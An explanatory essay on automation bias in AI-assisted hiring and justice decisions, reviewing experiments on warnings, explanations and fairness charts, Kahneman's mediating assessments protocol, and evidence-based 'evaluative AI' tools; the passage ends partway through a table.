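The EU's AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that the people who oversee them can understand the system's limits, override its output and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under a 2026 amendment, these duties will apply to recruitment software from 2 December 2027. Article 14 prescribes a procedure for one use, remote biometric identification, where at least two people usually have to verify an identification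 separately before anyone acts on it.

None of these rules requires a reviewer to judge the file before seeing the score. A Wisconsin judge may read the score first, with the warning beside it. Article 14 does not stop an employer from showing recruiters a ranked list as soon as they log in.

### The Wisconsin warning in an experiment

*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested warnings like Wisconsin's on 878 Americans who had served on juries. Participants considered 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years.

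The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk and their confidence, but not their decisions about bail. Participants also got no better at identifying defendants who later reoffended. Putting the warning into plain language made essentially no difference, and neither did adding that the machine's predictions were not very accurate.

Like the doctors in the anchoring experiment, participants could revise their estimates and still make the same decisions. For example, a participant might refuse bail whenever she puts the risk above 50%. If a high score leads her to estimate 70% and the warning lowers that to 60%, she still refuses bail.

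The score may also have had little influence on decisions, which would have left the warning little to correct. When Grgić-Hlača and colleagues showed people a program's forecast after they had answered, only 7.6% of answers changed. The finding about the warning therefore doesn't show that one would fail in a court where judges follow scores closely. It also concerns bail decisions by members of the public, whereas the Wisconsin court was ruling on sentencing by judges.

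### Why a warning can leave the file unread

Most of the Wisconsin warning concerns the tool in general. A judge who learns that the scores describe groups still doesn't know whether this defendant's score is too high or too low. The point about minority offenders is more specific, but it doesn't identify which individuals' scores are wrong. To find an error in a particular score, the judge has to look for evidence in the file, which may not contain any.

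Examining an application also takes effort, whereas lowering a confidence rating takes almost none. In Dell'Acqua's model, a warning can therefore make the recruiter less confident in a recommendation without changing what she does. In the earlier example, examining an application was worth 0.80 to her. Suppose she thinks a recommendation has a 95% chance of being right, and a warning lowers that to 85%. She will report less confidence if asked, but following the recommendation is still worth 0.85, so she leaves the application unopened. The warning would have to bring her estimate below 80% before she read the application.

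A warning that lowers trust without prompting anyone to read more can make decisions worse. The reviewer described earlier is right 60% of the time alone and 70% if she always defers to her tool, and she disagrees with it on 46% of files. If a warning makes her keep her own answer in a random half of the disagreements, her accuracy falls from 70% to 65%. But if it makes her reread the file whenever they disagree, and she then picks the right answer in 80% of those cases, her accuracy rises to about 79%.

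An employer needs to know whether a warning changes what recruiters read and whom they choose, but can't learn either from a survey in which recruiters say they trust the tool less after seeing the warning.

### Telling recruiters about errors and responsibility

Kupfer and colleagues analysed data from 93 people in Austria, 90% of them full-time students, who played HR professionals filling two jobs. For each job, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that supposedly used AI. The study recorded both their reading and their choices.

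The overview page listed each applicant with a rating. Participants could click through to an applicant's background, then to charts of education, abilities and personality, and finally to a transcript of the applicant's conversation with a chatbot. The researchers had planted three mistakes per job. Two applicants were rated too high given that they lacked an essential requirement, and one was rated too low because the dashboard didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants had to leave the overview page to find these mistakes.

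Everyone read basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all the relevant information. Another group read that Article 22 required them to verify the dashboard's ratings, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| Average per person | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility notice |
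|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed charts opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed charts opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Chatbot transcripts opened, second job | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Correct choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The error warning led to some extra checking. People who read it opened significantly more charts for the first job and more transcripts for the second. Kupfer and colleagues describe a tendency towards more checking on every measure, but their own averages show that people who had read the warning spent less time than the control group on the applicants' main background pages in both tasks.

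The extra checking did not produce significantly better choices. For the second job, some of it may have been spent on less useful material. Across all participants, more time and clicks on the background pages and charts were associated with better choices, while use of the chatbot transcripts was only weakly related to them. On the second job, the warning significantly affected only the use of the transcripts.

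Every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five, which left little room for improvement. With about 31 people per group, the experiment would also probably have missed a difference smaller than half an applicant. A harder task with more participants might have shown a benefit.

Participants who had read the error warning rated their own decisions higher than the control group did, averaging 4.26 versus 3.72 on a five-point scale. The scale's wording partly explains this apparent false reassurance. Two of its four questions asked whether participants had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's ratings unchecked. Participants who had opened more pages could truthfully give higher scores without believing that they had chosen better applicants.

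The responsibility notice had no significant effect on checking or choices, even though people who read it said they felt more responsible. Kupfer and colleagues suggest two reasons. Earlier research found that people perform better when they are responsible for how they reach a decision, but not when they are responsible only for its outcome. People in experiments also tend to expect to be evaluated, so the control group may already have felt responsible.

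### Who reads which applicants

In *The application of AI in digital HRM*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024) analysed the order in which people clicked through what appears to be the same experiment. The two papers share several authors and describe the same task and sample, so they shouldn't count as two independent tests of warnings.

In 31 of the 186 selections, participants never opened any applicant's details, and all of those selections contained mistakes. In the rest, people who spread their attention evenly across the applicants chose better than people who concentrated on a few. For the first job, 36 people looked most at the applicant at the top of the list, and for the second job, 20 did. Applicants at the bottom got much less attention.

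Malin and colleagues attribute this pattern to the AI's ranking. But people often start at the top of any list, and the experiment had no group that saw an unranked or shuffled list. The researchers' proposal to show applicants in random order is sensible, but they didn't test it in this experiment.

They also tested whether the error warning or the responsibility notice changed the link between even reading and good choices, and found that neither did. People who received the warning opened more pages in this analysis too, but spreading attention evenly across applicants was about as useful with a warning as without one, so the benefit came from reading the applications, regardless of what prompted it.

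### Explaining the advice

Unlike a general warning, an explanation could point to the evidence behind a particular recommendation. A recruiter who sees that the tool counted "no relevant certificate" against the payroll manager knows which page to open.

Five experiments, conducted in German with a total of 1,403 students and HR employees, tested this idea. Participants compared two-page résumés with a list of criteria for a quality manager at a car company and decided whether each applicant was suitable. Half of the 16 applicants were suitable. Some participants worked alone, while others received advice that was right for 75% of the applicants. Because the criteria were strict, a careful reader could find the correct answer in the résumé.

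Wrong advice lowered accuracy in all five experiments, including one with 242 HR employees. The first two experiments compared advice from an AI with advice from a person, and the other three tested explanations. In two of those, the tool highlighted the words in the résumé that had supposedly influenced its advice most. In the last, it showed a bar for each criterion, green if the applicant fully met the criterion and red if not. The bars should have made some mistakes obvious, for example when every bar was green but the AI rated the applicant unsuitable.

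Neither kind of explanation significantly reduced people's reliance on wrong advice or made them more accurate than people who got the same advice unexplained. In one experiment, people with highlighted résumés did better than people without any advice, but this didn't happen again when the researchers removed the 60-second limit, so more time did not solve the problem. People who received wrong advice with bar charts were more confident in their decisions than people who worked alone.

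Wrong advice had less influence than the total number of mistakes suggests. Participants followed wrong advice in about a tenth of all their decisions, which is around 40% of the times they received it. People working alone misjudged about 30% of the applicants, so about 30% of the decisions with wrong advice would have been wrong even without it. The figures are rounded, but the advice itself seems to have accounted for about ten percentage points. An explanation that halved this effect would have been useful, but the improvement would have been hard to detect.

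### Explaining the AI's bias

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of the tool's bias instead of the reasons for its advice. The researchers asked 48 Americans, half Black and half White, to grant or deny parole using profiles based on the Broward County data. Each participant made eight decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart. The chart supposedly showed how much the AI discriminated by race when it recommended denying parole, and which facts about the offender contributed to that discrimination.

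No AI ran during the experiment. The recommendations were right exactly half the time for every group of offenders, and a random-number generator produced the charts, so neither could help anyone predict who would reoffend.

Participants agreed with the AI in 58.85% of cases without the chart and 56.61% with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.305). Because the researchers had balanced the recommendations, someone who ignored them would agree about 50% of the time. Participants must therefore have denied parole more often when the AI recommended denial than when it recommended release, by about 18 percentage points without the chart and about 13 with it. So the recommendations influenced decisions even though they carried no information, and the chart did not clearly reduce that influence.

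Agreement is also a crude measure of a fairness explanation's effect. A chart could lead people to follow a tool less when they think it is biased and more when they think it is fair, without changing their overall agreement.

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts significantly reduced racial and sex bias. To measure racial bias, they took the difference between each participant's accuracy for Black and White offenders and ignored its direction, so that opposite biases couldn't cancel out. But this also kept chance differences from cancelling out, and those are larger when people make fewer decisions. One extra mistake about a Black offender changes the gap by 25 percentage points when a participant makes eight decisions, and by about six when they make 32.

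The table compares the observed racial gaps with the gaps expected from unbiased people who are right 60% of the time.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Average gap found | Gap expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 points | about 27 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 points | about 19 points |
| Recommendation and chart | 32 | 11.1 points | about 14 points |

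The gaps shrank about as much as they would by chance alone. Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation before the study and found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, but that result is hard to reconcile with the shrinking gaps. The charts may have reduced bias, but the experiment would need the same number of decisions in each condition to show it.

They also report that participants' decisions to deny parole became more accurate, with the share that proved correct rising from 45% without AI to 63% with the charts. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. The 45% is suspicious because half of the offenders reoffended. If participants were right about 60% of all offenders, they must, taken together, have been right about more than half of those they denied parole. An average of 45% is possible only if participants who denied parole once or twice counted as much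 as those who did so often. The share would therefore be least reliable in the condition with the fewest denials.

Participants also found the version with charts harder to use. On a standard 100-point usability scale, it scored 65, compared with 73 for recommendations alone and 76 for no AI.

### Remedies that did help

Some of the same remedies have worked in flight simulations. Kupfer and colleagues cite one in which making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. In another, people who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system performed better than people who were only prompted to verify it. This supports the AI Act's emphasis on awareness, though a pilot can often check a warning light against an instrument within seconds, while a recruiter may have to read an entire application. Two-person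 crews in the second simulation were as prone to automation bias as individuals, so an employer should be cautious about relying on a second reviewer who sees the same score.

More recently, Vicente and Matute found that warning people that the AI could be wrong made them adopt less of its bias. So a warning could be worth trying with recruiters who might otherwise copy a tool's racial bias, as the American résumé screeners did.

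Kupfer and colleagues also cite experiments in which people trained with an automated system that made mistakes. After seeing it fail, they checked it more and relied on it less in later tests. In terms of Dell'Acqua's model, seeing a tool fail may lower someone's trust enough to make checking worthwhile, while a warning about possible errors does not. The training also gives people practice at finding mistakes.

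An employer could continue that practice after the training ends. Kupfer and colleagues suggest programming deliberate errors into the tool and pointing them out when people miss them. Doing this with real applicants would be unfair, but the employer could mix in fictional applications for which the correct recommendation is known. This would also show how often recruiters catch wrong recommendations. The fictional applications would have to look real, or recruiters might read only those carefully.

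A different approach is to give advice less often. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) proposes a system that interacts with the user and offers advice only when the advice is likely to improve the decision. If the system gives no advice on files the reviewer would judge correctly alone, it can't mislead her there. But it has to predict when she is likely to be wrong, and it may give no advice when it would make the same mistake. She would also need to know that a lack of advice doesn't mean approval, or she might treat it as a recommendation.

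## Rating the evidence before judging the person

Hiding the AI's recommendation wouldn't stop reviewers from forming premature verdicts, because a recruiter can form one from the first page of a CV and a juror from the first witness. Psychologists have studied how such an early leaning changes the way people interpret later evidence. Daniel Kahneman, who ran the wheel of fortune experiment with Tversky, worked for part of his career on a remedy in which people rate each aspect of a case separately before judging the whole. Good evidence supports parts of the remedy, but nobody seems to have published a controlled test of the complete procedure.

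### Jurors who favour the side already ahead

Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo asked mock jurors to evaluate a case one piece of evidence at a time. According to the American Psychological Association's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001), 126 students judged a civil case and 122 a criminal one. In a second experiment, 148 people from a Wisconsin courthouse's jury pool followed the same procedure.

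Everyone first watched a 20-minute video that Wisconsin shows to prospective jurors, which included an instruction not to reach hasty conclusions. They then read the background, the opening arguments and a series of witness affidavits. As they read, they marked which side each piece of evidence favoured, which verdict they were leaning towards and how confident they were that this verdict would win in the end.

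Carlson and Russo were looking for predecisional distortion, which means reading new evidence as more favourable to the side currently ahead than it really is. To measure it, researchers need to know how the evidence looks to people who have no favourite. DeKay (2015), in *Predecisional Information Distortion*, a review of this research, describes studies that used a separate control group for this purpose:

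distortion = person's rating − control group's average rating

Distortion counts as positive if a juror's rating is shifted from the control group's average towards the side the juror is leaning to. Suppose jurors rate a witness from 1 (strongly favours the defendant) to 9 (strongly favours the plaintiff), and the control group's average is 5. A juror who leans towards the plaintiff and answers 6 has a distortion of +1, as does one who leans towards the defendant and answers 4.

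Some distortion towards the leading verdict appeared in 75% of the students and 85% of the prospective jurors. But if the researchers counted everyone whose ratings tilted even slightly towards the leading verdict, about half would qualify by chance alone. The amount of distortion is more informative. It was about twice as large among the prospective jurors as among the students, and it grew with people's confidence in the leading verdict.

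Carlson and Russo think the prospective jurors distorted the evidence more because they arrived with stronger beliefs. This is a guess, as the two groups probably differed in other ways too. The video didn't prevent distortion, but it may still have reduced it, since no group skipped the video for comparison.

*Predecisional distortion of product information* reports two experiments on choices between brands. People distorted the information even when they didn't have to choose, because they formed a preference privately. This makes it less likely that the jurors' bias came from having to keep naming a leader, which may have made them feel they should stick with it.

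### How an early lead sustains itself

Small distortions can add up. Suppose a juror starts out thinking that either side is equally likely to be right, and the first witness raises the odds to 2 to 1 for the plaintiff, or 67%. The next three witnesses are neutral, but because the plaintiff is ahead, the juror reads each of them as raising the odds by another 30%. The odds become:

2 × 1.3³ ≈ 4.4 to 1, or about 81%

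Had the first witness helped the defendant instead, the same three neutral witnesses would have left the juror 81% sure of the opposite verdict.

DeKay reports that in experiments, changing the order in which people see information typically changes the share who choose an option by 20 to 30 percentage points or more, even though everyone eventually sees the same information. Paying people for accuracy doesn't remove the distortion.

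Someone's tastes may give them good reasons to like both the first and second things they hear about an apartment, so DeKay and his colleagues included features that were identical in both apartments, such as a newly renovated interior. These features gave no reason to prefer either apartment, yet people rated them as better for the one that was ahead. The amount of distortion also helped predict which apartment they chose.

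Recruiters often judge one applicant at a time. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007), in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*, ran three experiments on this kind of judgement and found that people distorted later information to fit their first impression of the option. They attribute this to a desire for coherence. Someone who already thinks well of an applicant is uncomfortable with bad news that conflicts with that opinion, and so comes to see the news as less bad.

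The findings for professionals are more mixed. Physicians choosing between two diagnoses distorted the information, mainly by reading it as evidence against the diagnosis they favoured less. But in two such studies, the information they saw first did not influence the final diagnosis more than what came later. DeKay suspects this was because the researchers gave the later information more emphasis by asking more questions about it.

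Distortion differs from anchoring, though the two can easily occur together. In Englich's account of anchoring, a high sentencing demand makes incriminating facts come to mind more readily. In distortion, the reviewer has the fact in front of her but misjudges what it implies. A match percentage at the top of a screen could cause both, because it gives the reviewer a number to stay close to and an early leaning to defend.

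### The Israeli army's interview

Kahneman came across the problem in the mid-1950s, as a young lieutenant in charge of a new interview system for the Israeli army. Under the old system, interviewers chatted with each recruit for about fifteen minutes and decided where the recruit would do well. When the army compared these decisions with recruits' performance a few months later, the old system proved a miserable failure, according to RealClearBooks' *Interviewer for the War Machine* (2011).

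Kahneman replaced the chat with a fixed set of questions. The Wall Street Journal's *Daniel Kahneman* recounts that he made up the criteria, wrote questions to bring out relevant facts about each one and insisted that interviewers ask nothing else. They gave separate scores for sense of duty, sociability, energy, punctuality, independent thought and what the army then called "masculine pride".

Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony describe the results in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. A simple average of the six scores predicted recruits' performance better than the old interviewers' impressions had. More surprisingly, the new interviewers' intuitive judgements were also useful, provided they made them after scoring the six traits. Combining the average with these late judgements predicted performance best.

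Intuition doesn't have to beat the average to improve a prediction. It only needs to contain some useful information that the average lacks. Suppose that each correlates 0.30 with later performance, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and that they correlate 0.50 with each other. If the army gives them equal weight, the combined score correlates with performance at:

(0.30 + 0.30) / √(2 + 2 × 0.50) ≈ 0.35

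If the intuitive judgement merely repeated the average, so that the two correlated perfectly, the result would stay at 0.30.

Kahneman and his co-authors conclude that delaying the overall judgement makes intuition much more accurate. The army's experience fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it. The new interviewers asked different questions from the old ones and also scored traits separately, so either change could have improved their intuition. To test the delay, the army would have needed some interviewers to ask the new questions but give their overall impression before scoring any traits.

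### The mediating assessments protocol

Sixty years later, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony turned the army interview into a general procedure for large decisions, such as whether to buy a company. They call it the mediating assessments protocol. A mediating assessment is a rating of one aspect of the case, which stands between the raw evidence and the final decision. The protocol has three main requirements:

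- The decision-makers list a handful of criteria in advance.
- They rate each criterion on the facts that bear on it, without being influenced by each other or by the other criteria.
- They discuss the overall decision only after they have all the ratings in front of them.

The one exception is a fact that would settle the matter on its own, such as accounting fraud at the company for sale. If some criteria matter far more than others, the group should rate those first.

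For recurring decisions, the protocol recommends percentiles based on past cases. One venture capital firm that adopted it keeps a list of founders it has met and asks whether a new founder belongs with the best of them on, say, technical skill. This comparison is harder to fit to an existing opinion than a word like "strong", which can be high or faint praise depending on what the speaker already thinks. The firm also bans summaries of why it should invest until it has reviewed every rating. *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, an outline from the book *Noise* by Kahneman, Sibony and Cass Sunstein, likewise separates the ratings from the overall judgment and adds that the ratings should compare the case with similar ones wherever possible.

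The payroll applicant whose foreign certificate the software didn't recognise shows how this might work in hiring. Before anyone opens her file, the employer chooses four criteria and decides what evidence counts towards each. Four members of staff then rate one criterion each, as a percentile of earlier applicants for similar jobs:

| Criterion | What the rater finds | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification | A foreign certificate that covers nearly everything the domestic one does | 70 |
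| Accuracy | A work sample with one small mistake | 85 |
| Experience | Six years in payroll, then a year without a job | 60 |
| Reliability | A reference that calls her thorough but sometimes slow | 55 |

The average is 67.5. Suppose instead that one recruiter reads the whole file in the usual way, starting with the CV. The missing year makes him doubtful. He then reads "sometimes slow" as a polite warning and the small mistake as carelessness, and he doesn't bother to look up a certificate he has never heard of. He could defend each of these readings, but they all fit the doubt he already had. Under the protocol, the person who rates the reference doesn't know about the missing year.

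The four of them then see the ratings together and discuss for the first time whether to invite her. They don't have to invite everyone above a certain average. They might turn her down because payroll deadlines leave no room for a slow worker, but they would have to give that reason with her accuracy rating of 85 in front of them.

If the employer also uses the screening software, it makes sense to hide the 45% match until the panel has finished its ratings, for the same reason that Agudo and colleagues had people judge defendants before seeing the AI's estimate. Many of their participants soon gave up a correct first judgement. A panel with four written ratings would have more reason to keep its judgement, because a 45% match doesn't show which of the four is wrong. Whether that would make people stick to correct judgements is an open question.

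### What each study changed

The protocol and the army interview both combine measures that an employer could adopt one by one. Reviewers can rate each criterion separately, hold back their verdict until they have seen everything, and use a formula to total the ratings instead of forming an overall impression. The evidence for these measures differs a great deal.

The formula has the strongest support. Budzynski's master's thesis, *Autonomy-Enhanced-Judgement is a Promising Decision-Tool to Improve Hiring Decisions* (2022), summarises the meta-analysis by Kuncel and colleagues that Shu also cites. Across 17 studies, a fixed formula's predictions of job performance were more than 50% more valid than experts' overall impressions. Validity here means the correlation between the prediction and later performance, so if impressions had a correlation of 0.30, the formula's would be more than 0.45.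 The experts did worse even when they had more information than the formula used.

The rule can be crude. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, compared experts with randomly weighted rules. Budzynski reports that random weights still beat expert judgement, as long as each piece of information has some predictive value. A formula built from an expert's own past predictions also tends to outperform the expert. Both kinds of rule do better because they are consistent.

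Evidence also supports separate ratings, but their effect is harder to isolate. Kahneman and his co-authors say dozens of studies show that structured interviews are more accurate than unstructured ones. But a structured interview usually combines separate scores with fixed questions, and the interviewer also gives the final evaluation late. An employer who adopts only the separate scores can't count on the same improvement.

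*A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* gives some reason for doubt. It pooled 39 studies in which an assessor examined one candidate by several methods and then combined the results by judgement. The assessors' recommendations predicted job performance, but were no more accurate when the content of the assessment was more standardised. Standardisation may matter less than its supporters think, or the assessors may have gathered better information and then lost the benefit by combining it in their heads. The comparison is also between studies of different jobs and employers, and those differences could easily hide a real benefit.

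The most encouraging result on delaying the verdict comes from an experiment by Carlson and Pearo that DeKay describes. Distortion disappeared when people studied detailed descriptions of the options' attributes and their possible levels before starting the choice task. Apparently, they decided what each level was worth before they had a favourite to protect. For a recruiter, this would mean deciding what counts as a good reference before reading any, which goes further than promising to keep an open mind.

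Research on juries addresses the same issue in groups. In *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington distinguished two ways mock juries deliberated. Verdict-driven juries voted early, and jurors then used the evidence to argue for the verdict they had announced. Evidence-driven juries reviewed the testimony together before voting. They tended to deliberate longer and more thoroughly, but this doesn't show that voting later made them thorough, because the researchers did not assign the styles and careful jurors might both postpone the vote and examine the evidence well.

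The table sets out which measures differed in each comparison.

| Comparison | Separate ratings | Delayed verdict | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army: old impressions and new average | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Army: new average and late intuition | No | No | Yes |
| Kuncel and colleagues' meta-analysis | No | No | Yes |
| The 39 individual-assessment studies | Partly, through standardisation | No | No |
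| Carlson and Pearo's experiment | No, people studied the attributes beforehand | Partly | No |
| Hastie, Penrod and Pennington's juries | No | Yes, but by the jurors' own choice | No |

Carlson and Russo's experiments are missing because they didn't test a remedy. Their jurors rated each piece of evidence separately and still distorted it, which is a reason to doubt that a score sheet is enough. But the jurors also had to report which side was ahead after each piece, which the protocol forbids.

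### When a hidden favourite colours the ratings

A reviewer can follow the protocol exactly and still have a favourite. The brand experiments showed that a preference can affect ratings even when nobody states it. If the recruiter dislikes the payroll applicant from page one and then fills in all four ratings himself, the form will record his prejudice four times as if it were four separate findings.

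Averaging the ratings with a formula can't remove the effect of his dislike. If it lowers every rating by 8 points, the average also falls by 8 points, from 67.5 to 59.5. If four people each rate one criterion and only one of them dislikes her, the average falls by 2 points.

In an interview published by the NZ Herald, Kahneman says people tend to form a global impression unless they make a special effort not to, which is a strong argument for dividing the work. Sibony suggests giving different parts of the evaluation to different people and using percentiles to keep the ratings concrete. A large employer can split the work this way. A recruiter who works alone could rate every applicant's work sample first, then every reference, with the names hidden and the order shuffled each time, so that he would have trouble remembering whose work sample he liked when he reached the references. A judge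 who hears one defendant at a time can't use this method.

Carlson and Russo mention unpublished evidence that people can avoid or at least greatly reduce the bias once they know about it, but relying on this would be unwise. The jurors in their own experiments showed the bias even though they had just watched a video about hasty conclusions, and the error warning that Kupfer and colleagues gave recruiters led them to open more pages but did not significantly improve their choices. Explaining how an early favourite changes one's reading of the evidence might still work better than a general instruction to keep an open mind.

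### Intuition, interactions and the dislike of formulas

A simple average lets any strength make up for any weakness. An applicant who scores 95 for accuracy and 10 for qualification gets the same total as one who scores 52 and 53, even if the first can't legally do the job. One fact can also change how much another matters. "Sometimes slow" is a minor fault in someone who plans ahead, but it may be serious in someone who leaves things to the last day.

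Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against giving the criteria explicit weights because, they say, executives reject mechanical decisions that leave no room for intuition, including intuition about how the criteria interact. Their protocol instead puts make-or-break criteria first and leaves the final judgement to people who have seen all the ratings.

The protocol therefore leaves out the measure with the best evidence. Budzynski cites studies in which people made a rule's predictions less accurate by adjusting them, though the adjusted predictions were still more accurate than those based on impressions alone. If an interaction between ratings matters regularly, the employer can write it into the rule, for example by rejecting anyone without the legal qualification and averaging the other ratings for everyone else.

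The army found intuition useful as one more predictor alongside the average, which suggests a compromise. An employer could ask for an overall rating at the end and count it as a fifth score, rather than let the interviewer overrule the average whenever it feels wrong. If the panel gave the payroll applicant 50 overall, its doubts would lower her total from 67.5 to 64 but would not decide the outcome on their own.

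Reviewers may not accept even this much. Eichenauer (2024), in *The Gargantuan Gap*, notes that employers most often let the hiring manager combine candidates' results by judgement. Budzynski discusses several reasons people resist rules. They dislike losing control of the decision, they expect less credit from colleagues for a choice that a rule made, and some fear that a less qualified person or a computer could replace them. These worries have little to do with accuracy, so more evidence that rules work may not change many minds.

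Giving people some control may help. In one experiment that Budzynski cites, people were more willing to use a rule if they could choose the weights. In another, students used a rule more when they could adjust its predictions, regardless of how large an adjustment they could make.

Budzynski's own experiment tested whether such concessions reduced accuracy too much. 269 assessment professionals predicted the job performance of 40 applicants. Some combined the information in their heads, some adjusted the predictions of a rule, some designed their own rule, and the rest had to use a fixed rule. Predictions were more valid when people had a rule but kept some control than when they combined the information in their heads. The effect on their willingness to use such a method was less clear. People who adjusted a rule's predictions saw a number first, so part of the improvement may come from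 the useful anchoring Shu proposed.

### The cost in time

Kahneman and his co-authors say the protocol takes very little extra effort, and the venture capital firm told them it saves time. That is believable for a company purchase, where a team has already written a long report and only needs to add a rating to each chapter, but much less so for someone with 200 applications to read.

The American résumé screeners had about one minute per qualified applicant. At that pace, 200 applications take a little over three hours. Rating four criteria at a minute each takes more than 13 hours. If the recruiter starts with a make-or-break criterion that rules out half of the applicants, the total falls to about eight hours, but the employer then has to be sure that this criterion is fair. A recruiter who doesn't recognise foreign certificates, for example, would reject the payroll applicant in the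 first minute.

The Israeli army faced a similar burden because it interviewed every enlisted man individually. In *An Objective Group Questionnaire as a Substitute for a Personal Interview*, Tubiana and Ben-Shakhar set out to replace the interview with a questionnaire that recruits could fill in as a group. In bail hearings, a commissioner with three to seven minutes per defendant could perhaps rate two or three criteria, but couldn't assemble a panel.

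### The missing test

No published experiment seems to have compared the whole protocol with ordinary decision-making, with or without an AI's recommendation in the file. Kahneman and Sibony told their interviewer that the protocol's effectiveness is very hard to quantify, because strategic decisions are rare and their outcomes are difficult to compare. They offered encouraging anecdotes and the evidence on structured hiring. Members of the venture capital firm believe the protocol improved several of their investment decisions, but their confidence is weak evidence, since Hanson, the Dane County commissioner, was just as sure about his printout.

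Rating the evidence first would be much easier to test in hiring than in company purchases, because employers make many similar decisions and can later see how the people they hired performed. Researchers could take the files of past applicants whose job performance they know and randomly assign reviewers to four procedures. The first group would read each file and decide as usual. The second would state an overall impression and then rate the criteria, while the third would rate the criteria and then state an overall impression. The fourth would only rate the criteria, and a formula would turn the ratings into a decision. The second and third groups would differ only in when they gave their verdict, and the army never made that comparison. Adding a wrong AI recommendation to some files would show whether reviewers who have already rated the evidence are harder to mislead.

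## AI tools that supply evidence and leave the ranking to people

Rating the evidence before judging the person is slow when there are many applicants, but software could do much of the reading. It could find the certificate, work sample and reference in each file and summarize what each suggests, without giving a score or recommendation for the recruiter to anchor on. In experiments, people using similar tools copied fewer of the AI's mistakes, but the tasks were very different from hiring, and a list of evidence can also push people towards a verdict.

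### Bluster and Prudence

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues for such tools by describing two friends who help with difficult decisions. Bluster always gives an answer and then justifies it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are planning and gives you the evidence for and against it and any alternative, but never gives an answer. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

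Most decision software recommends one option and justifies it. Miller argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on that option, and that the usual explanations don't help because they only justify it. He proposes "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against each option and lets the person choose which options to examine. In his example, software for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor selects one, basal cell carcinoma. The screen then shows that the lesion's colour, scarring, bleeding and position on the back support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of skin lesions.

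Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who stayed open to every option did not do much better, so Miller does not ask people to keep an open mind. This is hard to reconcile with the mediating assessments protocol, which postpones the overall verdict. The best approach may depend on the work, since an anaesthetist can often check a diagnosis within minutes, while a recruiter who wrongly rejects an applicant rarely finds out.

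Miller recommends evaluative AI for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to think about. Choosing among five finalists for a payroll manager job would qualify, but a first screening of 200 CVs or a three-minute bail hearing probably would not. He also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more effort than accepting a recommendation.

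### Two screens for the payroll applicant

A recruiter might see the payroll applicant's file in either of these forms:

| | Recommendation screen | Evidence screen |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the page | 45% match, "reject" | No score, and a button to examine each option |
| Certificate | "No recognised certificate" | Against inviting her: certificate not on the software's list, with a link to it |
| Work sample | Not mentioned | For inviting her: only one small mistake |
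| Employment | "Gap of one year" | For: six years in payroll. Against: a year without a job |
| Reference | Not mentioned | For: "thorough". Against: "sometimes slow" |

The evidence screen still contains the software's mistake about the certificate, but the recruiter can open the certificate and check it. A 45% match does not show her what to check. She also sees the favourable evidence, which the first screen leaves out because it lists only reasons for the rejection.

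The evidence screen is less useful when there are only two options. Any evidence for inviting the applicant is also evidence against rejecting her, so a recruiter who tallies the entries will end up with something close to a score.

### How a tool can weigh evidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version of evaluative AI that calculates how strongly each fact supports an option:

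weight of evidence = log (probability of the fact if the option is right / probability of the fact if it is wrong)

A positive weight supports the option and a negative one counts against it. Suppose an employer's records give these figures for past payroll staff:

| Fact | Staff who did well | Staff who did badly | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of this standard | 60% | 30% | 2 | +0.69 |
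| At most one mistake in the work sample | 60% | 20% | 3 | +1.10 |
| A year without a job | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Reference mentions slowness | 15% | 20% | 0.75 | −0.29 |

The weights add up to 0.81. If half of similar applicants do well, this applicant's odds of doing well are 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance. A recruiter who thinks the year without a job is irrelevant can leave it out, which raises the odds to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. Le and colleagues allow for this by letting the person decide how much each fact matters.

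Adding the weights is valid only if the facts are independent both among people who did well and among people who did badly. If an illness caused both the slow work and the year without a job, adding their weights counts the illness twice.

### A test with house prices

Le and colleagues asked 302 people in the United States, Britain and Australia to classify the prices of 12 houses as low, medium or high. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without being told which price it referred to, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction. The AI was wrong about six of the houses, and participants did not know how often it erred.

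| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for an unnamed price | Evidence on all prices |
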